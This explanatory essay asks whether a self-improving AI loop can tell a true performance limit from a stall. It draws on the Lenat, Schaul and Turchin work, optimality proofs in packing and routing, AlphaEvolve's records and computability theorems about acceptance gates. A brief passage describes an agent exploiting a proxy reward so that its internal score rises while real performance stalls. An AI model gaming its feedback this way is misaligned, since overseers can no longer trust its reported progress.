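# Can a self-improving AI tell whether it has reached its limit or only stopped finding improvements?

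## What a stalled self-improvement loop looks like

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or its successors, and the improved systems continue the work. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and parts of it are now ordinary engineering. Language models revise their own answers, train on text they generated, and rewrite the software around them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on such methods from 2024 to 2026, 74% of which appeared in 2026.

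At some point, a self-improvement loop keeps producing new versions but none of them beats the best one so far. There may be no better version within the system's reach, or there may be one that the system cannot find, measure or learn. It would make sense to stop in the first case and to search differently in the second, but the record of failed attempts can look the same in both.

### The parts of the loop

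A self-improvement loop repeatedly proposes a change, tests it, and keeps it if it scores better. The *proposer* suggests the change; today it is usually a language model editing code, prompts or training data. The *evaluator* scores the changed version. It may be a test suite, a benchmark, a proof checker, a reward model (a network trained to predict ratings) or another language model acting as judge. An *acceptance rule* determines which versions survive, and the simplest rule keeps a version only if it beats the current best. The *budget* is the computing power, time and number of trials available. The *design space* is the set of all versions the system is both allowed and able to produce. Some agents can edit only their harness (the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model), so their design space contains every harness they could write but no new models.

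Chen and colleagues define self-improvement as a system taking part in producing a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". They separate bounded self-refinement, which works against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria. Nearly all the work they surveyed is bounded. The idea of a limit is also clearest in bounded work, because when a system changes its own criteria, its scores from before and after the change can't be compared.

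A *stall* is a stretch of the log with little or no further gain. A *local optimum* is a version that no small change improves, though a larger change might. The *limit* is the best score attainable for a stated design space, measure, and set of resources. Only the stall is visible in the log, because the other two depend on versions that the loop may never have tried.

### Two switches

Suppose a coding agent has two optional features. Feature A gives it a notebook file for recording what it has tried, and feature B instructs it to consult the notebook before each step. The agent scores 60 on its benchmark with both off. With only A on, it scores 58 because it spends time writing notes that it never reads. With only B on, it scores 57 because it keeps looking for a notebook that isn't there. These results don't show how it would score with both on. The notes might help, or they might be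 worthless and the agent would waste time on both features.

| Switch A | Switch B | Score if the notes help | Score if the notes are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 60 | 60 |
| on | off | 58 | 58 |
| off | on | 57 | 57 |
| on | on | 75 | 55 |

A loop that changes one switch at a time starts with a score of 60. It tries A, scores 58, and goes back, then tries B, scores 57, and goes back again. It has now run out of single changes to try, and its log holds the same three scores whether or not the notes help. If the notes are worthless, changing A and B together scores 55, and 60 is the limit. If the notes help, the pair scores 75, and 60 is a local optimum 15 points below the limit. Studying the log more closely can't distinguish the two cases, because adding the separate losses of two and three points predicts 55 in both. The loop would have to test A and B together, which it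 never did.

A system's limit depends on the design space, the measure and the computing budget, so whether the system has reached it has no answer until someone states all three. If the designers forbid the agent to turn on both switches, the limit is 60 in either world, because the design space no longer contains the pair. If the benchmark has sixty questions worth one point each, no version can score above 60, however capable it is. If the combination needs more computing time than the budget allows, the agent cannot reach 75.

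With two switches, one more test would show whether a better design exists. With fifty switches, there are 50 single changes from any starting point and 2^50 possible designs, or about 10^15. At one test a second, the loop could try every single change in under a minute, but trying every design would take about 36 million years. Trying every combination of up to five changes would take about 2.4 million tests, or roughly a month at the same speed, and the loop would still miss a gain that needs six changes at once.

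A single discovered gain refutes the claim that the loop had reached its limit, and experimenters who restart stalled agents are looking for such a gain. Failed attempts may make a nearby improvement less likely, but they never prove the claim while untested designs remain. Proof would require a certificate of optimality, an argument that none of the untested designs is better. For design spaces made of arbitrary programs, theorems rule out any general procedure for recognising the limit.

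Finding an improvement shows that a loop had not reached its limit only if the gain can be distinguished from luck. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a new engine is 1% better than the old one takes more than 10,000 games, with a result such as 5,050 wins to 4,950. If anything, the estimate is low. Ignoring draws, a new engine that was only as good as the old one would win by at least that margin about one time in six. It takes around 40,000 games for an edge of that size to be two standard deviations above chance. A loop with a smaller testing budget could produce a better version, test it, and discard it, and its log would show another failed attempt.

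### Three conditions for continued improvement

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, a 2024 paper by Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind, considers an agent learning in a closed system, one that takes in nothing from outside. An observer outside the system assesses the agent's performance, but the agent never receives that assessment, so it has to learn from a stand-in such as a reward function or a critic. Schaul argues that such an agent can keep improving if it has informative and aligned feedback, broad enough coverage of experience, and enough capacity. Failing each condition produces a different kind of stall.

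Feedback can mislead the agent by rewarding a stand-in for the real goal. The agent then learns to exploit the stand-in, and its internal score may keep rising while only the outside observer sees that performance has stopped improving or begun to fall. Feedback can also be too sparse, noisy or late to distinguish good versions from bad ones. The internal score then levels off too, because the acceptance rule has nothing to act on. More learning fixes neither fault because, as Schaul points out, reinforcement learning (in which a system adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards) cannot correct the feedback itself.

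Coverage fails when the agent's output, which it will later train on, becomes less varied. This can happen even when the evaluator makes no mistakes. Schaul points out that a critic that never ranks a worse behaviour above a better one still doesn't guarantee that the agent will *find* the better one. In the two-switch loop, only coverage failed. The benchmark would have scored the pair correctly in either world, but the proposer never suggested it.

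A loop can also stall because the system lacks capacity. It proposes a wide range of changes and scores them accurately, but it doesn't have the memory or computing power to learn or run better ones. In that case, gains return when someone adds resources and changes nothing else. Schaul sets this condition aside for most of his argument, on the grounds that computing power has kept growing and the constraint may be temporary. That assumes growth outside the loop, which doesn't help a system with a fixed budget.

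Schaul's position paper draws on experience with reinforcement learning and reports no experiment. He claims that an agent can master "any desired capability", but does not address the possibility that what is desired does not exist. In his example, an agent writes mathematical statements and proofs, the proof checker Lean verifies them, and the agent earns a point for each newly proved statement from a fixed collection. It also builds up a store of useful lemmas. The observer is waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that has been open since 1859, and in Schaul's account the agent eventually finds one. Suppose instead that the agent stops producing new results. Lean's verdicts are sound, so the cause could be insufficient coverage or capacity, or there may be no proof to find because the hypothesis is false or cannot be proved from the axioms in use.

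Schaul also observes that an agent's frozen parts cap its eventual performance. Unfreezing a part cannot lower the cap, since the agent could always set that part back to its old value. But he adds that the dynamics of learning may get in the way. In the example of the fifty switches, each new switch doubles the number of designs to search, so a system with more switches may get stuck at a lower score even though its limit is at least as high.

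### Systems that ran out of steam

The argument that began the subject does not include a stall. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones. Chen and colleagues cite this argument as the "intelligence explosion", the name it has kept. The argument holds only if, at each step, a better design exists and the machine can find it, and a stall puts both conditions in doubt.

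The first well-documented stalls occurred in programs written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM (1976) explored mathematics by applying heuristics, or rules of thumb, to concepts stored as short pieces of LISP code. It reached prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, but later stopped producing anything new. In *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983), Lenat attributed the failure to AM's inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. His next program, EURISKO, therefore treated heuristics as another field to explore.

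That turned out to be much harder than he had expected. Small code changes had turned good mathematical concepts into other good concepts, but they turned good heuristics into rules that were nearly always useless. Lenat argued that LISP is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the code tends to change the concept in a meaningful way, but that LISP has no such relation to heuristics. The remedy was a new language that spread each heuristic over dozens of labelled slots, after which small changes usually made sense again. In the terms used here, progress resumed when the design space was laid out so that single steps landed on viable designs. Lenat credits the new layout partly to design and partly to evolution. The loop was also never fully closed, since Lenat sometimes intervened. The writer George Johnson describes him leaving EURISKO to run overnight and reading the results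 in the morning, sometimes encouraging the promising conjectures and weeding out mistakes.

EURISKO also had a crude rule for when to give up on a topic. It kept a separate list of tasks for each topic, and when a list grew too short, it merged that list into a broader one. In one run it split off a list for designing fleets in the game Traveller, ran out of things to try, and days later merged the list back into Games. It did this because it was short of proposals, so better fleets might still have existed. Lenat warned that fields often appear to stagnate between bursts of discovery, and that a researcher or machine that leaves each topic as soon as progress levels out will only ever make superficial discoveries.

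Researchers disagreed about why the two programs, AM and Eurisko, stopped. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an online AI digest, counted three successive explanations from Lenat and his co-authors. The first was a lack of new heuristics. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, shifted the emphasis to how the programs represented concepts. A paper by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum then held that a program needs "a massive fraction of consensus reality already in the machine". Dietterich complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of the three. He hypothesized instead that AM's operators happened to generate a space dense in interesting mathematics, so brute force would have done nearly as well. As partial support, he cited Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, whose operators rediscovered arithmetic from addition to iterated exponentiation without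 any guiding heuristics.

Ken Haase at MIT partly reimplemented both programs. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) concluded that discovery halts when a program cannot use its new concepts as raw material for further ones. Without that feedback, the number of definitions a program can reach is only polynomial in the number of starting concepts, whereas with it the number grows exponentially with each cycle. His main example is CANONIZE, the heuristic that took AM from lists to numbers. It worked only once, because it could recognise only a few kinds of pattern in list structure and the "numbers" it produced had no structure left for it to work on. Haase did not yet have results from his repaired version when he wrote, so his diagnosis too rests on reading the code and was not confirmed by a program that resumed making discoveries. If he is right, AM may have been close to the limit of the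 small space its own operators could reach, while most of mathematics lay outside that space.

By the 2000s, many researchers had drawn a general conclusion from cases like these. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reports that they called the belief that a machine could improve itself without bound the "bootstrap fallacy". Their evidence was half a century of learning systems that had stalled at a disappointing level. They also argued from inductive bias, the built-in preferences that let a learner generalise. A stronger bias speeds up learning but makes the learner more likely to get stuck at a local maximum. Hall accepts their conclusion for many particular machines but not for machines in general. He argues that if it held generally, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, which it did not, and that the scientific community shows no apparent upper bound on what it can learn.

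His counterexamples weaken the inference from past stalls to a universal barrier. They don't establish his own conclusion that unbounded improvement is possible, because any history of improvement is finite. Multicellular animals show that single-celled life was not the limit of evolution, but evolution could still have a limit further on.

Turchin describes obstacles that a self-improving agent would meet, most of which could stop it well below its limit. Testing is difficult because the number of internal states to check grows exponentially with the number of variables, and a system past human level has no tasks of known difficulty to measure itself against. Self-modification is risky because a program that rewrites the code it is running may crash, which fits Lenat's experience that EURISKO's changes to its own control code always produced bugs. An agent can avoid the crash by building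 a separate successor, but then it has to test the successor and stay able to switch it off. Turchin expects an agent to continue only where the benefits are clear, so a careful one might stop while improvements are still available.

He also expects diminishing returns at each level of the system, from hardware to learning to code, though gains at different levels may multiply. Thirty levels that each doubled performance would give a factor of about a billion. He offers that figure as a conservative guess, and it depends on the levels being independent. His example for a single level is computer chess, where he estimates that playing strength grows roughly as log(log(log *N*)) with the number *N* of processors. He observes that this function almost stops growing after a certain point. But it has no upper bound, so a player whose strength followed it would seem to have stalled even though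 enough additional processors could still raise its strength to any level.

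## Proving that nothing better exists

Mathematicians and programmers have proved that some board-game strategies, short programs, travel routes and arrangements of spheres cannot be improved. They do this either by examining every candidate or by deriving an upper bound, a value that no candidate can exceed, and then showing that one candidate reaches it.

### Checking every design

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta announced that it had solved checkers by proving that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. The group worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play it needed reached those positions. Proving that a player can hold the draw requires only one adequate reply to each of the opponent's moves, so the group could skip most of the game's roughly 5 × 10^20 positions.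 No future program can do better than draw against a perfect opponent. A program that already draws all those games could still learn to beat weak opponents more often, but that is a separate measure with its own limit.

Superoptimisers apply exhaustive search to code. An ordinary compiler applies known rewriting rules until none fits, whereas a superoptimiser tries every sequence of machine instructions, shortest first, until one computes the required function. Henry Massalin's 1987 program, the first to be called a superoptimiser, found a four-instruction routine that returns the sign of a number. A single wrong answer is enough to reject a candidate, so a few tests can show that no shorter program works even when they can't prove that the routine found is correct. The result covers only the instructions that the programmer included in the search, and the number of programs to test grows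 exponentially with length. With 50 instructions to choose from, there are 6.25 million four-instruction programs, which a machine testing a million a second could check in about six seconds. At the same speed, checking every twelve-instruction program would take nearly eight million years.

An exhaustive search proves that nothing better exists only if it covers the whole space, and a bug that skips part of the space also produces the answer "nothing found". *Climbing the SkyLadder* (Ganesh, 2026) addresses this problem for a search that an AI agent programmed. The search was for the smallest Kochen-Specker set in three dimensions, a problem from the foundations of quantum mechanics. A Kochen-Specker set is a set of directions to which nobody can assign yes-or-no values without breaking certain rules about perpendicular directions. Two earlier searches, of about 12,000 processor-hours each,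 had shown that any such set has at least 24 members. The agent reformulated the search, which made it 25,000 times faster at size 23, and ruled out size 24 as well on one laptop.

Ganesh's proof can be checked without trusting the agent's code. The search writes out certificates, and separate programs check that these account for all 1,748,733 structures that the proof must cover at size 24. The proof assistant Lean verifies that the checking programs are sound. Readers still have to trust the mathematical statement of the problem, Lean, and the handling of the files and logs. The smallest known set has 31 directions, so sizes 25 to 30 remain open.

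### Discarding designs in bulk

Larger spaces become manageable if one argument can eliminate many designs at once. *Branch and bound* splits the design space into parts and computes an upper bound on the scores in each part. If that bound is no higher than the best score already found, the search drops the whole part without testing it. For example, if an agent has fifty on-off switches and the best score so far is 60, a proof that no design with the first switch on can score above 58 would eliminate half of the 2^50 designs.

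The *optimality gap* is the difference between the best score found and the upper bound for the whole design space. If the agent scores 60 and no design can score above 63, it can gain at most three more points, regardless of how its past attempts failed. A gap of zero proves that no design scores higher than the best one found.

The travelling-salesman problem asks for the shortest closed route through a set of cities. Solvers find a lower bound on its length by relaxing the rules, for instance by letting a route use half of one link and half of another. Relaxing the rules can never make the best answer longer, so no genuine route can be shorter than the best relaxed one. The solver then adds constraints that every genuine route satisfies, each of which may raise the bound. When the constraints stop helping, it branches into two cases, one that requires a particular link and one that forbids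 it.

In 2006 a team that included David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook used this method to prove that a route through 85,900 points, taken from a chip-making problem, was the shortest possible. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. The proof took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. For a map of 1.9 million places around the world, the best known route is less than 0.05% longer than the proven lower bound. Nobody knows whether a shorter route exists, but it would be less than 0.05% shorter, which for many purposes is reason enough to stop searching.

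### Kissing numbers

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 1694 Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed whether the answer in three-dimensional space was 12 or 13. It is 12, but nobody proved it until 1953. Mathematicians ask the same question in other dimensions, where a sphere is still the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre. They know the exact answer only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, according to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

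Any valid arrangement gives a lower bound, but an upper bound has to cover every arrangement, including those nobody has thought of. The solutions in dimensions 8 and 24 use a technique called the linear programming bound. Cohn and Elkies credit these solutions to Odlyzko and Sloane and, independently, to Levenshtein. The argument in dimension 8 fits into a few lines.

Represent each touching sphere by a vector of length 1 pointing from the central sphere towards it. Two spheres avoid overlapping exactly when their vectors are at least 60 degrees apart, which means that their inner product *t* (the cosine of the angle) is at most 1/2. Now take the polynomial

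f(t) = (t + 1)(t + 1/2)² t² (t − 1/2).

Suppose an arrangement has *N* spheres and we add up *f*(*t*) over all *N*² ordered pairs of vectors, including each vector paired with itself. For two different vectors, *t* lies between −1 and 1/2, where *f* is zero or negative. Each of the *N* vectors paired with itself has *t* = 1 and contributes *f*(1) = 9/4, so the total is at most 9*N*/4. The polynomial also belongs to a class of functions for which the total over any *N* points on the sphere is at least *N*² times the function's average, which is 3/320 in dimension 8. Therefore 3*N*²/320 ≤ 9*N*/4, so *N* ≤ 240.

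In dimension 8, a highly symmetrical grid of points called the E8 lattice gives an arrangement of 240 spheres touching a central sphere. This equals the proven upper bound, so no arrangement can have more. A similar argument proves that the 196,560 spheres of the Leech lattice are the maximum in dimension 24. In most other dimensions, the best known upper bound is higher than the number of spheres in the best known arrangement.

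| Dimension | Best arrangement known | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 44 | 4 |
| 8 | 240 | 240 | 0 |
| 11 | 604 | 868 | 264 |
| 24 | 196,560 | 196,560 | 0 |

The gap between the best known arrangement and the upper bound can close when someone lowers the bound, even if no one finds a better arrangement. In dimension 4, the best known arrangement had 24 spheres touching a central sphere, while the linear programming bound allowed 25. Oleg Musin ruled out 25 by adding geometric arguments to the linear programming method, which showed that the known arrangement was already optimal.

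### AlphaEvolve in dimension 11

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to rewrite the better ones, and scores the results. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems. For kissing numbers, they fixed the number of spheres in advance and penalised overlap, so a penalty of zero meant a valid arrangement. In dimension 11, AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres. According to *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), Mikhail Ganzhinov had previously reached 592, and before him the record had been 582 for roughly 40 years.

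The new arrangement proved that 592 was not the limit. AlphaEvolve's stopping at 593 was much weaker evidence that 594 is impossible. The upper bound was 868, which left a gap of 275. *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025) traces most of the recent improvements in such bounds to a "three-point" method, which constrains triples of spheres as well as pairs. AlphaEvolve contributed nothing to the upper bounds, because Georgiev and colleagues had no framework for using it to establish strong ones. They thought further work could probably improve the records AlphaEvolve had set.

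Other agents soon did so in dimension 11. Bianchi and colleagues opened EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents share solutions and discuss them in a forum, on 19 March 2026. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) announced 604 spheres on 13 April. Progress there had also stalled along the way. Several agents made small improvements to arrangements whose overlap penalty stayed near 0.156, until one submitted a different arrangement with a penalty of 0.0119. Another agent replaced the platform's score with a smoother one, which cut the remaining error from about 10^-10 to 10^-50. It then noticed that most inner products, on the scale it was using, were very close to whole numbers, and made them exact, which gave a valid arrangement of 594 spheres. The same method reached 600, and a search through a larger family of algebraic coordinates found 604. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions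 25–31* (Takhanov and Yun, 2026) still gives 604 as the record in September 2026.

So 593 spheres was not the mathematical limit, and it was almost certainly not the limit of what AlphaEvolve's programs could produce either. AlphaEvolve can write programs hundreds of lines long, and one that printed the coordinates of the 604 spheres would have been a valid entry and would have run instantly. The comparison with later agents doesn't show why AlphaEvolve missed the 604-sphere arrangement, because those agents were scored differently, had public solutions to build on and had more attempts.

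Another problem in the AlphaEvolve experiments shows that a failed search does not prove that nothing better exists. The problem concerns how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, and lower values are better. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032. Georgiev and colleagues report that Damek Davis then made a very thorough study with different optimisation methods and could not improve on that value. Bianchi and colleagues list two later results that are lower, the better of which is 1.5028609. The proven lower bound is only 1.28, so even lower values may be possible.

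The other problem asks for the smallest Nikodym set, a set of points in a finite grid that satisfies a condition about lines. On a grid of *q*² points, where *q* is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that omitted on the order of *q* log *q* points. The experimenters then told it that a set could omit about *q*^(3/2) points, which is far more when *q* is large. This information was enough to restart the search. With no other change described, AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that omitted on the order of *q*^(3/2) points.

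Georgiev and colleagues suggest that tools of this kind could one day label some problems "AlphaEvolve-hard". Such a label would mean that a problem is hard for one method, but it would not show whether the best known answer is optimal.

### Old records

The history of packing problems gives little reason to find a long stall more convincing than a short one. John Leech set the kissing-number records in dimensions 17 to 21 in 1967. Cohn and Li (2024), in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions*, beat all five by between 256 and 2,048 spheres. Earlier constructions had taken cross sections of the Leech lattice arrangement, but Cohn and Li changed the signs of some coordinates to open up space. Leech's records in dimensions 22 and 23 still stand. In dimensions 5, 6 and 7, the best known arrangements date from the nineteenth century or earlier, and nobody has proved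 them optimal.

An old record can turn out to be the limit. In 1979 Walter Trump packed 11 unit squares into a larger square with sides of about 3.877. The Squares Project's *11 Unit Squares in a Square* lists a claimed 2026 proof that no smaller square can hold them, but the proof is self-published and not peer-reviewed. If it is correct, Trump's packing was optimal throughout its 47 years as the record, whereas Leech's five records lasted 57 years and none was optimal.

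A near miss also doesn't show whether a better result is possible. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (Takhanov, Assylbekov and Yun, 2026) fits 841 spheres around a central one in dimension 12, up from 840 in earlier arrangements. Its best attempt at 842 has a smallest angle of 59.94 degrees instead of the required 60. A valid arrangement may lie nearby, or the last 0.06 degrees may be unattainable.

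Takhanov and Yun give a clear example of a search that failed because the answer lay outside the space it searched. In dimension 25, they started from 197,056 spheres and rotated one block of them against the rest, looking for a gap. They found none, but wrote that this did not prove there was none. They then changed the height of the block's points above the others. Spheres within the block overlap if the height is below 1/2, and there is no room for an extra sphere at each pole if it is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, nothing overlaps and a sphere fits at each pole, so the arrangement gains two spheres. Rotation could not have found this arrangement because rotating a block doesn't change the distances within it.

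Later that month, Yang and colleagues beat the new total of 197,058 with 197,580 in dimension 25, and reported records in eighteen other dimensions. They observe that arrangements that "appear saturated in one representation retain exploitable freedom in another". By November, *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) had raised the bounds in thirteen dimensions, including seven of those nineteen.

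### What smoothness can guarantee

An upper bound can also come from an assumption about how fast the score changes. Suppose an agent has one numerical setting that runs from 0 to 10, and the score never changes by more than *L* points per unit. If the agent tests values spaced *h* apart across the whole range, every untested value lies within *h*/2 of a tested one. No untested value can therefore beat the best score seen by more than *Lh*/2.

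Let *L* be 10 and the best score seen be 60. With a spacing of 1, the agent makes 11 tests and can rule out any score above 65. With a spacing of 0.1, it makes 101 tests and can rule out any score above 60.5. It can also skip some tests, because no setting within two units of one that scores 40 can score above 60.

With more settings, testing a grid gives the same guarantee if the score changes by at most *L* whenever no setting moves by more than one unit. But each added setting multiplies the number of tests.

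| Number of settings | Tests for a bound of 65 | Tests for a bound of 60.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 101 |
| 2 | 121 | 10,201 |
| 5 | 161,051 | about 10^10 |
| 10 | about 2.6 × 10^10 | about 10^20 |

At one test a second, testing would already take more than 300 years for the tighter bound with five settings, and more than 800 years for the looser bound with ten.

The guarantee also depends on knowing *L*. The steepest change in the log may be too low an estimate, because a steeper one may lie between two tests. For code, there may be no useful *L*. Deleting one character can take a program from its best score to zero, so adding one character can produce an equally large improvement.

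### Why absence is harder to verify

To prove that a better version exists, a system only has to produce it. A computer can quickly check the 604 spheres in dimension 11 by comparing 182,106 pairs, and the check doesn't depend on how the agents found the arrangement. Bianchi and colleagues used 30 to 80 significant digits or exact integers because an invalid arrangement can differ from a valid one by less than ordinary computer arithmetic can detect. Proving that 605 spheres are impossible would require ruling out every arrangement of 605, and the best proof available rules out only arrangements of 869 or more.

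Complexity theory has a precise version of this asymmetry. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. coNP is the class for which every "no" has such a proof. "Is there a route through these cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because a route that short is the proof. Nobody has found a kind of proof that can be checked quickly and works for every "no" to this question.

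Most complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that NP and coNP are different classes. If they are right, some travelling-salesman problems have no quickly checkable certificate of optimality, and even a more intelligent prover could not write one. This concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, so it is compatible with success on a particular map of 85,900 points. Some kinds of problem don't have this difficulty. In linear programming, where both the score and the constraints are linear, every optimal solution has a short proof that nothing better exists.

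An evaluator that can confirm an improvement by scoring one version of a self-improving AI may therefore not help confirm that no improvements are left, since that requires an argument about every possible version.

### What a general self-improving system lacks

Every proof so far relies on a fixed design space. The 868 bound applies to all arrangements in dimension 11, however an agent represents or searches for them. An agent that writes new tools, installs software or trains a successor changes what it can produce, and a proof about its old options doesn't cover the new ones.

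The proofs also need an agreed score. Sphere overlap and route length are precisely defined, but "better at AI research" has no comparable definition. A developer can use a benchmark instead, but a perfect score then shows only that the AI can't improve further on that benchmark.

A useful upper bound is even harder to find. A benchmark with a maximum score of 100 gives a bound of 100, which is of very little use to an agent stalled at 60. A tighter bound would require a theorem about all the programs the agent could become, and no general procedure can produce one for arbitrary programs. Physics also limits computation, but those limits are too far above present systems to explain why one has stalled.

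Parts of a self-improving system can still have informative bounds. If a routine for multiplying matrices runs at 95% of a chip's maximum arithmetic rate, no rearrangement of the same operations can make it more than about 5% faster. But that bound assumes the operations stay the same. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method repeatedly to large matrices reduces the total arithmetic.

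## Why no general procedure can recognise the limit

No program can read every self-improving system and correctly report whether a better version is within its reach, which is what a developer might want to know when a system stalls. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for a simple model of the self-improvement loop. They use tools from the logic of the 1930s to 1950s and claim only the model and its consequences as new.

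### Agents, scores and gates

Moser and colleagues treat an agent as a program. A language model's weights and the code that runs them form a finite string of bits, which another program can read and run. Each agent has a true score, which depends on what the program does, not on how its code is written. The score may be *uncomputable*, meaning no program can work it out for every agent.

A *gate* combines the evaluator and the acceptance rule. It reads the current agent and a proposed replacement, and must always stop and output "accept" or "reject". A gate is *sound* if it never accepts a version that isn't better, and *complete* if it never rejects one that is. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

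In their example, an agent scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when run on the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. An observer can confirm a score of 1 by waiting for the output. But an agent that is still running after a billion steps may be about to output 1, or it may run forever.

### A candidate that defeats the gate

Suppose that someone has written a gate that is both sound and complete. Take a current agent that stops and outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now consider a candidate, *q*, with these instructions:

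1. Run the gate on the current agent and *q*.
2. If the gate accepts *q*, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects *q*, output 1.

If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is no better than the current agent, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is better, so the gate isn't complete. The gate always stops, so it must either accept or reject *q*, and therefore no gate can be both sound and complete.

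The candidate has to refer to its own code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that this is always possible, although it looks circular. A simple case, familiar to programmers, is a program that prints its own source code.

The argument also works for more realistic scores, such as a success rate on a benchmark or the expected reward in a simulated world, as long as the score depends only on behaviour and some behaviour scores higher than another. The candidate then imitates the lower-scoring behaviour if the gate accepts the candidate, and the higher-scoring one if the gate rejects it.

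Any sound gate therefore rejects some genuine improvements, so a long run of rejections doesn't show that none of the proposed changes were improvements.

### Searching for any improvement

A loop doesn't need a correct verdict on every candidate, because one improvement is enough to continue. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a *searcher*. It receives the current agent and the code of the proposer, which produces a possibly endless list of candidates. The searcher must always stop and return either a candidate from the list or "none found".

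Suppose a searcher returned only real improvements and always returned one when the list contained one. It would then return "none found" exactly when the list held no improvement, so it would detect the limit of whatever the proposer could produce.

Moser and colleagues show that no searcher can always either return an improvement or correctly answer "none found". They build a proposer whose first candidate runs the searcher on that same proposer, then outputs 0 if the searcher returns that candidate and 1 otherwise. All the other candidates are copies of the current agent, which scores 0. If the searcher returns the first candidate, that candidate scores 0 and is no improvement. If the searcher returns a copy of the current agent or answers "none found", the first candidate scores 1 and the searcher has missed it.

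A detector that only answered yes or no, without naming the improvement, couldn't exist either. If the current agent scores 0 and the proposer offers the same program over and over, the list of proposals contains an improvement exactly when that program stops and outputs 1. A detector that was right about every such list could therefore tell whether any given program stops and outputs 1. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem in the 1930s shows that no program can do this.

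In this example, a loop can still do half of the task, which is to find a candidate that outputs 1 if there is one. It can do this by running all the candidates side by side, giving each a few more steps in turn. If no candidate will ever output 1, the loop will run forever, and at every point its log will be the same as the log of a loop that is one step away from its first success.

### Coin flips, hidden gates and human reviewers

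Many real gates are less predictable than the one in the proof. For instance, a language model acting as judge may give different verdicts on the same candidate. Moser and colleagues show that randomness doesn't help. Suppose a gate flips coins, always stops, and gives the wrong verdict on any given pair of agents at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could then go through every possible sequence of flips, calculate how often the gate accepts, and accept if the gate does so at least half the time. That program would be sound and complete, which the proof shows is impossible.

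Hiding the gate's code stops a proposer from writing the candidate *q*, but *q* still exists, so the gate still lacks the guarantee. Secrecy also doesn't last well, because a proposer that sees which candidates pass can learn to predict the gate. Giving the gate memory doesn't help, because for each state its memory can be in, some candidate defeats it.

A gate that consults a person falls outside the theorem, because a person isn't a program guaranteed to give an answer. Moser and colleagues treat this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the loop. But falling outside the theorem doesn't mean that a human reviewer would recognise the limit any better.

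### Limits that nobody can confirm

The result about gates is close to a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. Rice's theorem concerns what programs do, not how their code is written. If some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has the property. "Scores higher than the current agent" is such a property. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists the theorem among the obstacles to searching the space of all programs, since the search has to test each redesign. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about generality, that an agent with a limited budget cannot in general certify that it, or its successor, will do well on tasks it has not seen.

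Rice's theorem does not settle whether a better program exists. Other theorems describe cases where a better program always exists, and cases where a best program exists but nobody can prove it is the best.

No compiler can translate every program into the smallest program that behaves the same way, a result computer scientists jokingly call the full-employment theorem. The smallest equivalent of any program that runs forever and outputs nothing is a one-instruction loop. A perfect compiler would turn every such program into that loop, and so would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Every correct compiler therefore misses the smallest translation of some program. Adding a special case for that program produces a better compiler, so there is no best one.

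Yampolskiy describes a compiler that optimises its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes nothing would change. The full-employment theorem shows that a better compiler still exists, at least if we judge compilers by the size of the programs they produce. But the better compiler may be no more useful in practice, since its only advantage might be a special entry that shortens one program nobody runs.

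In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Gregory Chaitin calls a program *elegant* if no smaller program has the same output. Every computable output has at least one elegant program, so there is a limit to how far a system can shorten a program without changing its output. But any given set of axioms can prove only finitely many programs elegant.

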